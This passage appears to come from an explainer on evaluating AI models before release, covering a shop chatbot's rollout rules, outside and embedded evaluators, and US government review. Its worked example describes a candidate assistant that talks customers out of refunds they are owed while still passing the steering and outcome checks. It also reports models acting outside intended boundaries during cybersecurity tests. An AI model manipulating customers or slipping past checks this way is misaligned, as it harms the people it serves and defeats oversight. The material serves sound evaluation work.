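Some regressions are acceptable if the candidate makes fewer wrong decisions. Its replies may be up to 20% longer and up to three seconds slower, and its friendliness ratings may fall by up to 3 percentage points. The shop's manager may accept a somewhat larger regression of this kind, or lift the fifth block after an investigation, but has to record the reason and the names of those who disagree. Nobody may lift the first four blocks, so the developers have to either fix the candidate and test it again, or show that the test was faulty and rerun it on both versions.

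The rollout then has four steps:

| Step | Customers who get the candidate | Length | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | None | 1 week | Staff have read every disagreement and found no new kind of serious failure |
| First customers | 5% | 1 week | Staff find fewer than 13 mishandled conversations in about 140 |
| A/B test | 50% | 4 weeks | No planned check crosses the limit for harm |
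| General release | Everyone | Open-ended | The old version stays ready for 30 days |

The limit of 13 assumes that the current version mishandles 5% of conversations. A candidate that is just as good would reach the limit about 2% of the time, and one that mishandles 10% would reach it about 65% of the time. Roughly a third of the candidates that mishandle 10% would therefore go on to the A/B test, which has far more conversations and so is more likely to detect the problem.

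Any member of the returns team can order a rollback without asking permission. The rule requires one if a single customer receives a wrong payment or dangerous advice, if the candidate reaches either limit in the table, or if for an hour it keeps customers waiting more than 30 seconds. Staff then review every conversation the candidate handled and contact the customers it treated wrongly. The shop should rehearse a rollback before the first customers arrive, because an untested one may not work.

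#### When the tests pass and five testers object

Suppose the candidate fails only 6 of the 200 routine requests, gives no dangerous advice, and writes refusals that 97% of customers understand. Forty-five of the 50 testers are happy with it. The other five say, each in their own words, that it seemed to be trying to talk them out of a refund.

Under a rule based on averages, the shop would release this candidate, since 90% of testers approve. Under its actual rule, the shop holds the release because five testers objected without conferring, which is above the threshold of three. Five objections out of 50 are also compatible with about 3% to 22% of customers feeling the same way.

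A staff member reads the logs and finds that the candidate often replies to a refund request with "Many customers find that tightening the lid solves this. Are you sure you want to return it?" The candidate never offers a voucher or an exchange, so it passes the check for steering. Four customers give up after this reply, but those runs also pass the outcome check because it counts each customer as having withdrawn the request.

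The team writes a new test case in which the customer clearly asks once for a refund that is due. To pass, the candidate must pay the refund without asking for a second confirmation. It fails in 11 of 20 runs. The developers change the candidate's instructions, rerun all the tests, and show the new version to a few new testers before the silent run begins.

If the logs had contained nothing unusual, the manager could have lifted the block in writing and asked staff to count abandoned requests during the first week. The rule would not have blocked the launch if the five testers had raised five unrelated matters of taste.

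### Independent evaluators

The people who apply the shop's rule all work for the shop. An outsider has less reason to want the launch to go ahead and may notice problems the team no longer sees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues similarly that, for the most capable models, outside assessments validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

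The value of an outside test is limited by the access and time testers get. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what developers have disclosed about both. OpenAI began recruiting experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, while testers of GPT-4o had roughly two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. Such figures can make the testing look more thorough than it was, because testers with a week of access may not spend the whole week testing, and the version they receive may differ from the one released to the public.

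Outside testing has its own dangers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted outside the intended boundaries during cybersecurity tests at two outside partners. In some of these tests, testers deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so the partner's security has to be very good.

Money is another difficulty. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist. The shop can get some of the benefit of outside evaluation cheaply by paying a consumer lawyer a fixed fee to read 50 refusals, and agreeing beforehand that the findings go straight to the owner.

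#### OpenAI's offer of testing during training

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI offered to let outside groups assess its models during training as well as before launch. This is a good idea in principle, because by the time a model is ready for release, the developer has already spent the money to build it and probably picked a launch date, and its own staff may have been using the model for months. Some faults are also easier to spot during training. An outsider who examined how the April 2025 update was trained might have asked how rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings would affect its behavior.

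The offer named no partners and set no terms, although ten days earlier Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles OpenAI published with the offer. Assessors would examine OpenAI's "safety cases", which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

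In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying training, evaluations and use inside the company for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says. But OpenAI decides on requests for more access, can ask for redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce therefore can't use the public report to warn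 anyone about a model before its release. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the terms Transluce lists would let Transluce stop a launch.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. The lack of access to messages matters because staff reportedly discussed the GPT-4o problem in a message channel. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

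Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but insists that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. The terms he quotes from Apollo Research usefully bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and they allow Apollo to explain how any redactions limit its conclusions. Readers of the reports should look for those explanations first.

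### Government review in the United States

The US government now also has a role in some releases. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and work with it to choose those partners.

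The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the whole process before public release can take longer than 30 days. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The main argument for this review is that a model that is very good at finding software weaknesses helps attackers as well as defenders. According to CIO Dive, early access is meant to give agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure time to prepare. The government also has classified knowledge of threats that a private evaluator lacks, and it already had some experience with testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that a centre within NIST had voluntary agreements to test developers' models before release for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks.

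One objection to government review of AI models before release is the delay. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed signing the order over fears for American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

A subtler objection is that a voluntary review may not stay voluntary. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, and Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, reported this under the line "So much for voluntary review." The preview began 24 days after the order, before the agencies' 60-day deadline for designing the voluntary framework. A developer can legally refuse such a request, but it may not want to quarrel with a government that is also a customer and a regulator. Under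 formal rules, both sides would at least know their obligations. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, has called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements.

The order's review is also narrow. It would not have caught the flattering GPT-4o update, which had nothing to do with hacking. On 29 September, six companies signed a broader White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. However, no date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could therefore keep its pledge and still release a model that its auditor has not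 examined.
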